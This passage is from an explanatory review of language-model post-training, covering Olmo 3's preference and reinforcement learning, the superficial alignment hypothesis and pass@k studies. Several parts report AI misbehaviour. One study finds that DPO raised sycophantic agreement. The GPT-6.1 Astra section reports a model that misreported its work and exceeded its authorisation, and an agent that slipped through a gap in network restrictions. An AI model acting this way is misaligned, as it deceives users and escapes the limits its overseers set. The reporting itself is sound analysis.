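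Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response in the DPO data, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's reasoning would be better, so no person or model compared the responses. The training therefore used the mathematics of preference learning on data that recorded no one's preferences. When the researchers used the preferred responses for more SFT on a 7-billion-parameter development model, its average score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weaker ones, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. The model benefited from the contrast between the responses even though it had nothing left to gain from imitating the better ones.

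During reinforcement learning, programs checked the answers to about four-fifths of the prompts, which covered mathematics, code and precise instructions. Qwen3 32B scored the responses to the rest, which were general conversation. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

Longer training, however, lowered the model's conversation score. After the first release, the team continued the run from 750 to 2,300 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, another test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, a larger drop than the usual variation between runs on this test. DPO had raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6, so by this measure reinforcement learning had cancelled DPO's whole gain in conversation.

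People still contributed to Olmo 3. Some prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots and some from volunteers at OpenAssistant, and the researchers chose what to reward. The Qwen and DeepSeek models that supplied responses and judgements had themselves been post-trained, so human preferences could have reached Olmo 3 indirectly.

Models trained without human raters can still become sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users, and that the higher rate persisted through RLVR. Preference pairs from a large and a small Qwen model had a stronger effect than pairs chosen with GPT-4.1. A model can therefore learn sycophancy from the difference between two other models, as well as from human raters'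 liking for agreement.

Other developers order the stages differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the Apertus 1.5 model went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, followed by training in which several teacher models guide the new one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that begins with SFT on 17 public datasets, continues with reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF for "open-ended quality where no hard verifier exists". Many recent systems use preference training for much the same purpose.

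### How much computing post-training uses

Post-training used to account for a very small share of computing costs, as it did for InstructGPT. For Olmo 3, it took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and long-context training on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster would have cost $2.75 million for the whole period.

Days are a rough measure because the stages used different numbers of GPUs. The base model took about 43,000 GPU-days, based on the run sizes that Ettinger and colleagues give. The 21-day extension of reinforcement learning used 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, equal to 11% of the base model's total. This percentage compares hardware time, not the number of calculations. During reinforcement learning, about five times as much GPU capacity went to generating responses as to updating the model, and generating long responses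 leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

The 11% also leaves out SFT, DPO, earlier reinforcement learning and failed experiments. It comes from one fairly small model, so the share in the largest commercial systems could be very different. Still, the direction of change makes sense, because a checkable reward keeps improving a model for longer than a reward model does. Olmo 3's scores were still rising on some tests when the team ran out of compute.

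### Publishing the intended behaviour

Written guidance matters more when a model does the judging, and developers have begun to publish it. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's.

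In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to train reasoning models on written safety rules. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply and writes an answer. Another model, also given the rules, selects the best examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using a judge that is given the rules. The fine-tuning step resembles Anthropic's context distillation of 2021, but it also teaches the model to reason explicitly about the rules removed from the prompt.

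Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, with some principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer replacement that explains why Anthropic wants the models to behave as it describes. The company uses Claude models to turn this document into training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

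These documents let outsiders criticise a company's aims, which was almost impossible when the aims existed only in private ratings and instructions to contractors. The documents can't show whether training achieved those aims, so developers have to test the model to find out.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's models failed such tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work.

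According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. In the same tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

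This trade-off suggests that the reward used in post-training is one possible cause. If that reward depends mainly on whether a task was finished, an agent that takes an unauthorised shortcut can receive as much reward as one that asks first, and sometimes more. If so, developers could correct the problem by changing the reward. But OpenAI had not identified a cause when it announced the decision.

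Earlier that month, OpenAI had also stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. It then paused training, evaluation and other use with tools for its most capable models. Because the pause covered evaluation and use as well as training, it looks more like a way to contain the agents than a judgement about which stage had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI continued to refine GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model, which suggests that it expected further training to fix the problem. This is evidence of how a leading developer works, but it doesn't prove that unwanted behaviour comes from post-training or that more post-training will remove it. The "underlying model" may already have had some post-training. OpenAI would also have had a strong reason to keep a pretrained network even if pretraining were partly to blame, since replacing it would mean repeating what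 is usually the most expensive stage.

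## 2023 to 2026: the claim that post-training teaches only style and format

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and three universities proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" for the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers who try to fix a model by training it further, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, assume that later training can change a lot.

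The hypothesis makes separate claims about knowledge, abilities and data. The first is that models get their knowledge from pretraining, so a model that can name the first person on the Moon learned the name from web pages and books, not from contractors' example answers. The second is that skills such as solving equations also come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues derive the third from these two: if a model lacks only the right format, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to teach it. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another, because a model that has learned the right format also looks more knowledgeable and more able.

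### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts paired with responses. They took 750 of these pairs from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, and took 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning. The resulting model, LIMA, answered 300 new prompts, and crowdworkers compared each answer with one from another assistant.

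The crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

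A smaller experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and when the researchers chatted with LIMA, it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so they probably brought out something LLaMA had already learned.

More data of the same kind did not seem to help. In one experiment, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not raise the grades that ChatGPT gave its responses. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

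### What a preference test misses

The comparisons with commercial assistants don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Those assistants started from different base models, so LIMA's results reflect the quality of LLaMA as well as the value of 1,000 good examples. The Alpaca version started from the same base model, but its examples differed from LIMA's in both quality and number.

The prompts also gave style a large role. They included requests for a shakshuka recipe and for advice on helping a clever six-year-old make friends, both of which have many acceptable answers. A reader comparing two answers to either request can tell which is clearer and more thorough, but not which model could solve a harder problem.

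Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a model can do much better than another on style but much worse on ability. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their answers, using the judging instructions from the LIMA experiment. It rated the LIMA copy's answer better in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K copy's answer better in 0.24%.

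The comparison used GPT-4o as the judge instead of people, but Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another. Preferences can also track accuracy. When Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions that require several facts in sequence, the copy trained for the task was more accurate (36% against 21%), and GPT-4o preferred its answers by 57% to 20%.

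### Exam scores and changed tokens

Exams with an answer key avoid this problem. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%. Scores rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and fell from 66.7% to 57.8% on AP Calculus. Chance may explain much of this, since the rise in chemistry amounts to only 7 more correct answers out of 60.

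The prompts supplied the format through worked examples with explanations, and RLHF then added almost nothing to the average score, as the hypothesis predicts. But OpenAI had not designed its RLHF to improve exam results, so this doesn't show that other post-training would add nothing. The company didn't compare written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured the model that had learned to follow instructions. It had also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so even the base model had been trained on problems like those in one standard test.

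Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how post-training affects individual tokens. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. In one answer, the tokens it ranked first included the key word, "Chihuahua", and details of the dog's weight and length. The tokens it ranked lower were often parts of refusals or words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

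These counts understate what post-training does. At each token, the base model was given the chat model's answer so far, so it never had to produce the earlier part itself. A single token can also matter a lot. If the base model ranks 7.8% of the chat model's tokens below third place, a 300-token answer contains about 23 of them, and one could be the digit that makes a sum correct.

If post-training mostly changes such words, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, much shorter than Anthropic's 14 conversations from 2021. It contains general instructions and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points where suitable and a closing summary. OpenAI's models scored the results from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

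| Base model | With only a template around the question | With the three-example prompt | The developer's own post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For two of the three models, the prompt did better than the developer's post-training. Mistral apparently lost some knowledge in fine-tuning. Its post-trained version wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with the prompt gave the new name. However, these scores have the same weakness as LIMA's, because the prompt's examples imitate ChatGPT's style and OpenAI's models did the scoring. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models were weak at mathematics and coding with or without fine-tuning, and they accept that such tasks may still require fine-tuning.

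### More examples, better reasoning

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about data on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples. The score *P* closely followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

Additional data helps more when *b* is smaller. The table shows the fitted values for Llama 3 8B and how much the curve rises with ten times as many examples.

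| Task | *a* | *b* | Increase in score from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that need several facts | 11.54 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following precise instructions | 31.06 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 10% |

In mathematics, the curve gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the full training set. The curve must eventually flatten, because it would otherwise pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

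Zhou and colleagues' claim about data was only that a small set of examples could be sufficient. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, which their curves refute. The curves are compatible with the weaker claim, because a model trained on 100 examples reaches more than half the accuracy of one trained on 7,500.

The types of error are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. GPT-4o checked the wrong answers for mistakes in format, reasoning and arithmetic. Format improved little after the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. Later training therefore improved more than style. Whether it created a new ability is less clear, since the prompts contained no worked examples and the models may have been learning to apply more reliably a method they already had. Raghavendra and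 colleagues allow for this possibility.

They also tested the claim about knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had the most-streamed song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning on the events.

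| Starting model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 65 | 12 | 37 |
| Model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions | 32 | 81 | 27 | 55 |

Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, and models can use them in new questions. The two-step scores are better evidence of this, because the direct questions were also the training prompts. However, the model trained on multi-step questions answered 32% of the direct questions before its training data included any of the events, so it was either guessing better or using knowledge that the base model had but didn't produce. A model could also gain a hundred facts from fine-tuning and still have learned its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining.

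### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from everything else. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The output layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to give each possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues kept the inner layers of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only an adjustment to the matrix, Δ*W*:

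$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,f(x)$$

Chen and colleagues trained the adjustment to make the base model's probabilities match those of Llama 2 Chat. The adjustment can change which words the model favours but not how it processes the preceding text, so they count any resulting gains as superficial.

| Test | 7B base | 7B adjusted | 7B Chat | 13B base | 13B adjusted | 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
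| ToxiGen: toxicity score, lower is better | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 34 | 66 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 71 |

The adjustment removed all of the toxic output and did equally well on a test of harmful requests. On average, it reproduced only 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. The hypothesis holds up well for avoiding harmful text, though these tests don't measure a model's values.

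In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The adjusted model calculated the three costs correctly, as $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the final addition to deeper processing that the output layer can't supply.

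The example also shows that style and ability are hard to separate in a language model. Writing out a calculation in steps is a format, but it lets the model use each result in the next step. Part of the improvement in mathematics can therefore come from a change in style.

### Measuring the claim in bits

These studies use different tests of whether a change is superficial. Zhou and colleagues count examples, Lin and colleagues count changed tokens, and Chen and colleagues restrict which layer may change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a common measure, the amount of information someone has to add to a model.

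Their measure comes from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because the program usually has to contain them all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend this idea to tasks. A task *T* consists of possible inputs, the probability of each one and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program *P* with an average score of at least δ:

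$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model's parameters θ, without counting them in its length, the complexity becomes:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English and plan each solution. With a good pretrained model, a short prompt and a few lines of code might be enough. The new form of the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

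No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper limits on the minimum. They counted the Python script and any data or parameters it loads, but not standard software libraries. They measured examples and prompts by their compressed length, using the model to compress them. This length is roughly the model's cross-entropy loss summed over the text, in bits. Text the model predicts well adds little, so the length mostly reflects information the model lacks.

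The programs were short. Without adaptation, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which were the Python script, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. The first stage of that model's pretraining used about 24 terabytes of text.

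Under this definition, the supporting evidence consists of different ways to write a short program, which can contain a prompt, a few training examples or a small set of added parameters. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for those of medium length and added parameters for the longest. Raghavendra and colleagues' power law is also compatible with the hypothesis under this definition, since more examples make a longer program and achieve a higher score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that changing only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. That method's poor results in mathematics therefore don't show that a model needs a lot of added information to do better.

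On this account, post-training makes a high score reachable with a much shorter program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the pretrained version's best GSM8K score was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think post-training brought out what the model had learned in pretraining. But 82.8% is 24 points higher than any score they got from the pretrained version, so it is equally possible that the model learned something new. The post-training data included questions based on GSM8K's training set, and the pretrained version seems to date from before midtraining, which may account for part of the gain.

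The new definition also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. It doesn't specify how short a program or how high a score has to be, and nobody can measure how complex a task is without a model. The length of a program also doesn't measure how hard it is to find. The combination to a safe is only a few digits long, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try thousands of combinations. Developers usually want to know how much data and computing they need, and they can't work that out from the length of the final program.

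### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the hypothesis is that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and much of what it needs for many tasks, so a little added information can make it perform well. The stronger claim, that post-training teaches only style and format, is wrong. Larger sets of examples improved reasoning after the format had stopped improving, and fine-tuning added facts that the base model lacked.

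A prompt of about a thousand tokens raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5, so very little text can determine whether an assistant helps with a dangerous request or refuses. The people who write examples and compare answers may add little to a model's knowledge and still largely decide how the model uses it.

Most of this evidence comes from prompting, imitation of example responses, and RLHF. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is a harder test of the claim about abilities, because the model learns from its own attempts.

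## 2025 to 2026: whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. LIMA's hypothesis implies that the base model already had most of the ability behind this improvement. Many researchers believed instead that reinforcement learning had taught the model new ways to reason.

The disagreement depends partly on what it means for a base model to lack an ability. The hard question is whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model would almost never have solved. Requiring that the base model never produce a correct solution is too strict, because the softmax gives every possible text some probability. But if lacking an ability only means not solving a problem reliably, a model that succeeds on half of its attempts would still count as lacking it.

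### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If there are *N* problems and the model solves problem *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, then:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Nobody can observe *p*ᵢ directly. Researchers therefore collect *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

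$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers among 10 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model solves each one with probability 0.1. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
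| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks more than five times as good as the base model, but from nine attempts onwards the base model is ahead. This pattern would suggest that training concentrated an existing ability. The base model could already solve the six problems on which the trained model excels. Training made those solutions common, but the trained model lost the solutions to the other four problems.

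### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross this way in mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

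They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
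| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on new problems by 15 points with one attempt and lowered it by less than one point with 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 3 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4. But three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left the model slightly ahead of the base model on new problems at 256 attempts.

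Individual problems show the same concentration. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the competition that DeepSeek used, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model could solve, and solved one that the starting model could not.

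The losses likely occur because training rarely encounters a success on a hard problem. In the runs above, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the problem then provides no useful signal. Meanwhile, successes on easier problems keep changing the parameters the model uses for everything. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to restore the variety of its outputs, recovered only part of the losses.

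Other kinds of post-training don't seem to have this limit. Imitation, for example, can bring in solutions from outside the model's own attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same base model and the same mathematics dataset. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, reinforcement learning solved 41% and imitation 36%. With 256 attempts, imitation solved 67%, the base model 63% and reinforcement learning 55%.

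### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 tries. A base model could therefore narrow the gap with a trained one without understanding any more mathematics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that occasional false successes can affect results when a model gets this many attempts.

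Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand to check whether its correct answers came from valid reasoning. They looked at 25 school mathematics problems that the model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one for 5 out of 6. These results are reassuring, but they cover only 31 problems.

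One of the solutions they print as correct also depends on luck. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade and a bag of candy hearts. In its last calculation, the model adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but even a check by hand can accept a solution that contains errors.

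The coding results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed in coding too, so although guessing may exaggerate the base models' advantage in mathematics, it can't easily explain the whole pattern.

### Longer training

Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. Researchers at NVIDIA developed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trains for far more steps and uses several methods to keep the model exploring. One is to periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that more training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve.

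Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its released models on 3,404 questions. The second version of the ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. The mathematics tests allowed at least 4,096 attempts per problem, enough for random guessing to solve nearly every AIME problem, so the other subjects are more informative. In those subjects, the ProRL model solved 39 questions that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 113 that the ProRL model did not.

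ProRL's effects differed between two versions of graph colouring, a puzzle in which a model must colour the points of a network so that no linked points match. On a hard version, ProRL raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the base model and the ProRL model solved every puzzle. On a version with 20 points, the ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore seems to let models solve some new problems, though fewer than they lose the ability to solve.

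NVIDIA also reports that the gains from reinforcement learning shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance stagnated or even began to decline. The starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to that model, not what it added to pretraining.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards could improve models in some families but not in others. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) write that the training amplifies behaviour the model learned in pretraining. If a model already has a useful habit, such as writing out its working, training may make the habit more frequent whatever the reward.

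In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) connect this to the fact that Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning much better than Llama models do, a difference they attribute largely to midtraining. They cite an experiment in which Llama models midtrained on structured reasoning responded about as well as stronger Qwen models. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen's base models answer questions without being prompted to.

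Because random rewards can also raise a model's score, a higher score alone is poor evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right, though correct rewards may still teach it something. This problem matters a great deal for research that relies on Qwen models, including the work of Yue and colleagues, which mostly uses them.

### New combinations of old skills

A model can also solve a new problem by combining steps it already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. One function might move the last letter to the front, which turns "cat" into "tca", and another might replace each letter with the next in the alphabet. Applying both in turn gives "udb". After reinforcement learning, models could handle combinations that the base model could not, and Yuan and colleagues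 conclude that these are new skills.

Learning skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the models still failed at most problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. Models that practised single operations improved at those operations, but not reliably at tasks that combined them.

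Training on combined problems works better than training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. Accuracy was 69% after training on pairs and 40% after training on single problems for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% and 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The models then solved games with more numbers than they had practised on, using arrangements of operations new to them, although some arrangements stayed difficult.

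However, the combinations must not be too difficult for the model at the start. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%, even with twice the training budget of a two-stage method. In that method, supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Learning the individual skills first also helps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that imitated solutions to combined tasks scored 10% on a zero-shot test. A model of the same size that first learned the separate skills and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning scored 37%.

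### Controlling what the model learned first

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary base model has already learned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoided this problem by using an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. It has only 11 numbers, and each problem gives them new names, such as "e7" for 5. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the steps, which suits the first kind of problem, or undo them from the end, which suits the second.

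Researchers fine-tuned three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions to problems of two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

| Methods in the example solutions | Short problems, before reinforcement learning | Longer problems, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
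| Both, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The three versions had the same score before reinforcement learning. During training, the version that knew both methods learned which one to use for each problem, but neither of the others discovered the method it was missing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the "aha moments" in DeepSeek's model arose similarly, when training selected a habit of rechecking that the model already had. The comparison used short runs on a small model, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never produce a new method.

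Zhang and colleagues also controlled pretraining by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, such as ones about the animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

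On problems within the range of pretraining, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Beyond that range, the result depended on the practice problems. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. There was no gain when the practice problems were already familiar or much too hard.

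Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting, such as teachers in a school. This text contained only simple problems with two operations. When it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include enough simple problems in that setting, but did not have to include long solutions.

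With the same amount of computing, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Using 20% of the computing for reinforcement learning and the rest for midtraining gave the best first attempts on problems just beyond pretraining. Giving reinforcement learning a much larger share worked better on the hardest problems.

Zhang and colleagues call the gains in pass@128 true gains in capability, but they may come from greater reliability at each step. If a model gets each operation right 70% of the time, it will complete 20 in a row about once in 1,250 attempts, and its pass@128 will be about 10%. At 95% per operation, it will succeed on more than a third of its attempts, and its pass@128 will be almost 100%. The model can now solve problems it almost never solved before, although it has only become more reliable at steps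 it could already do.

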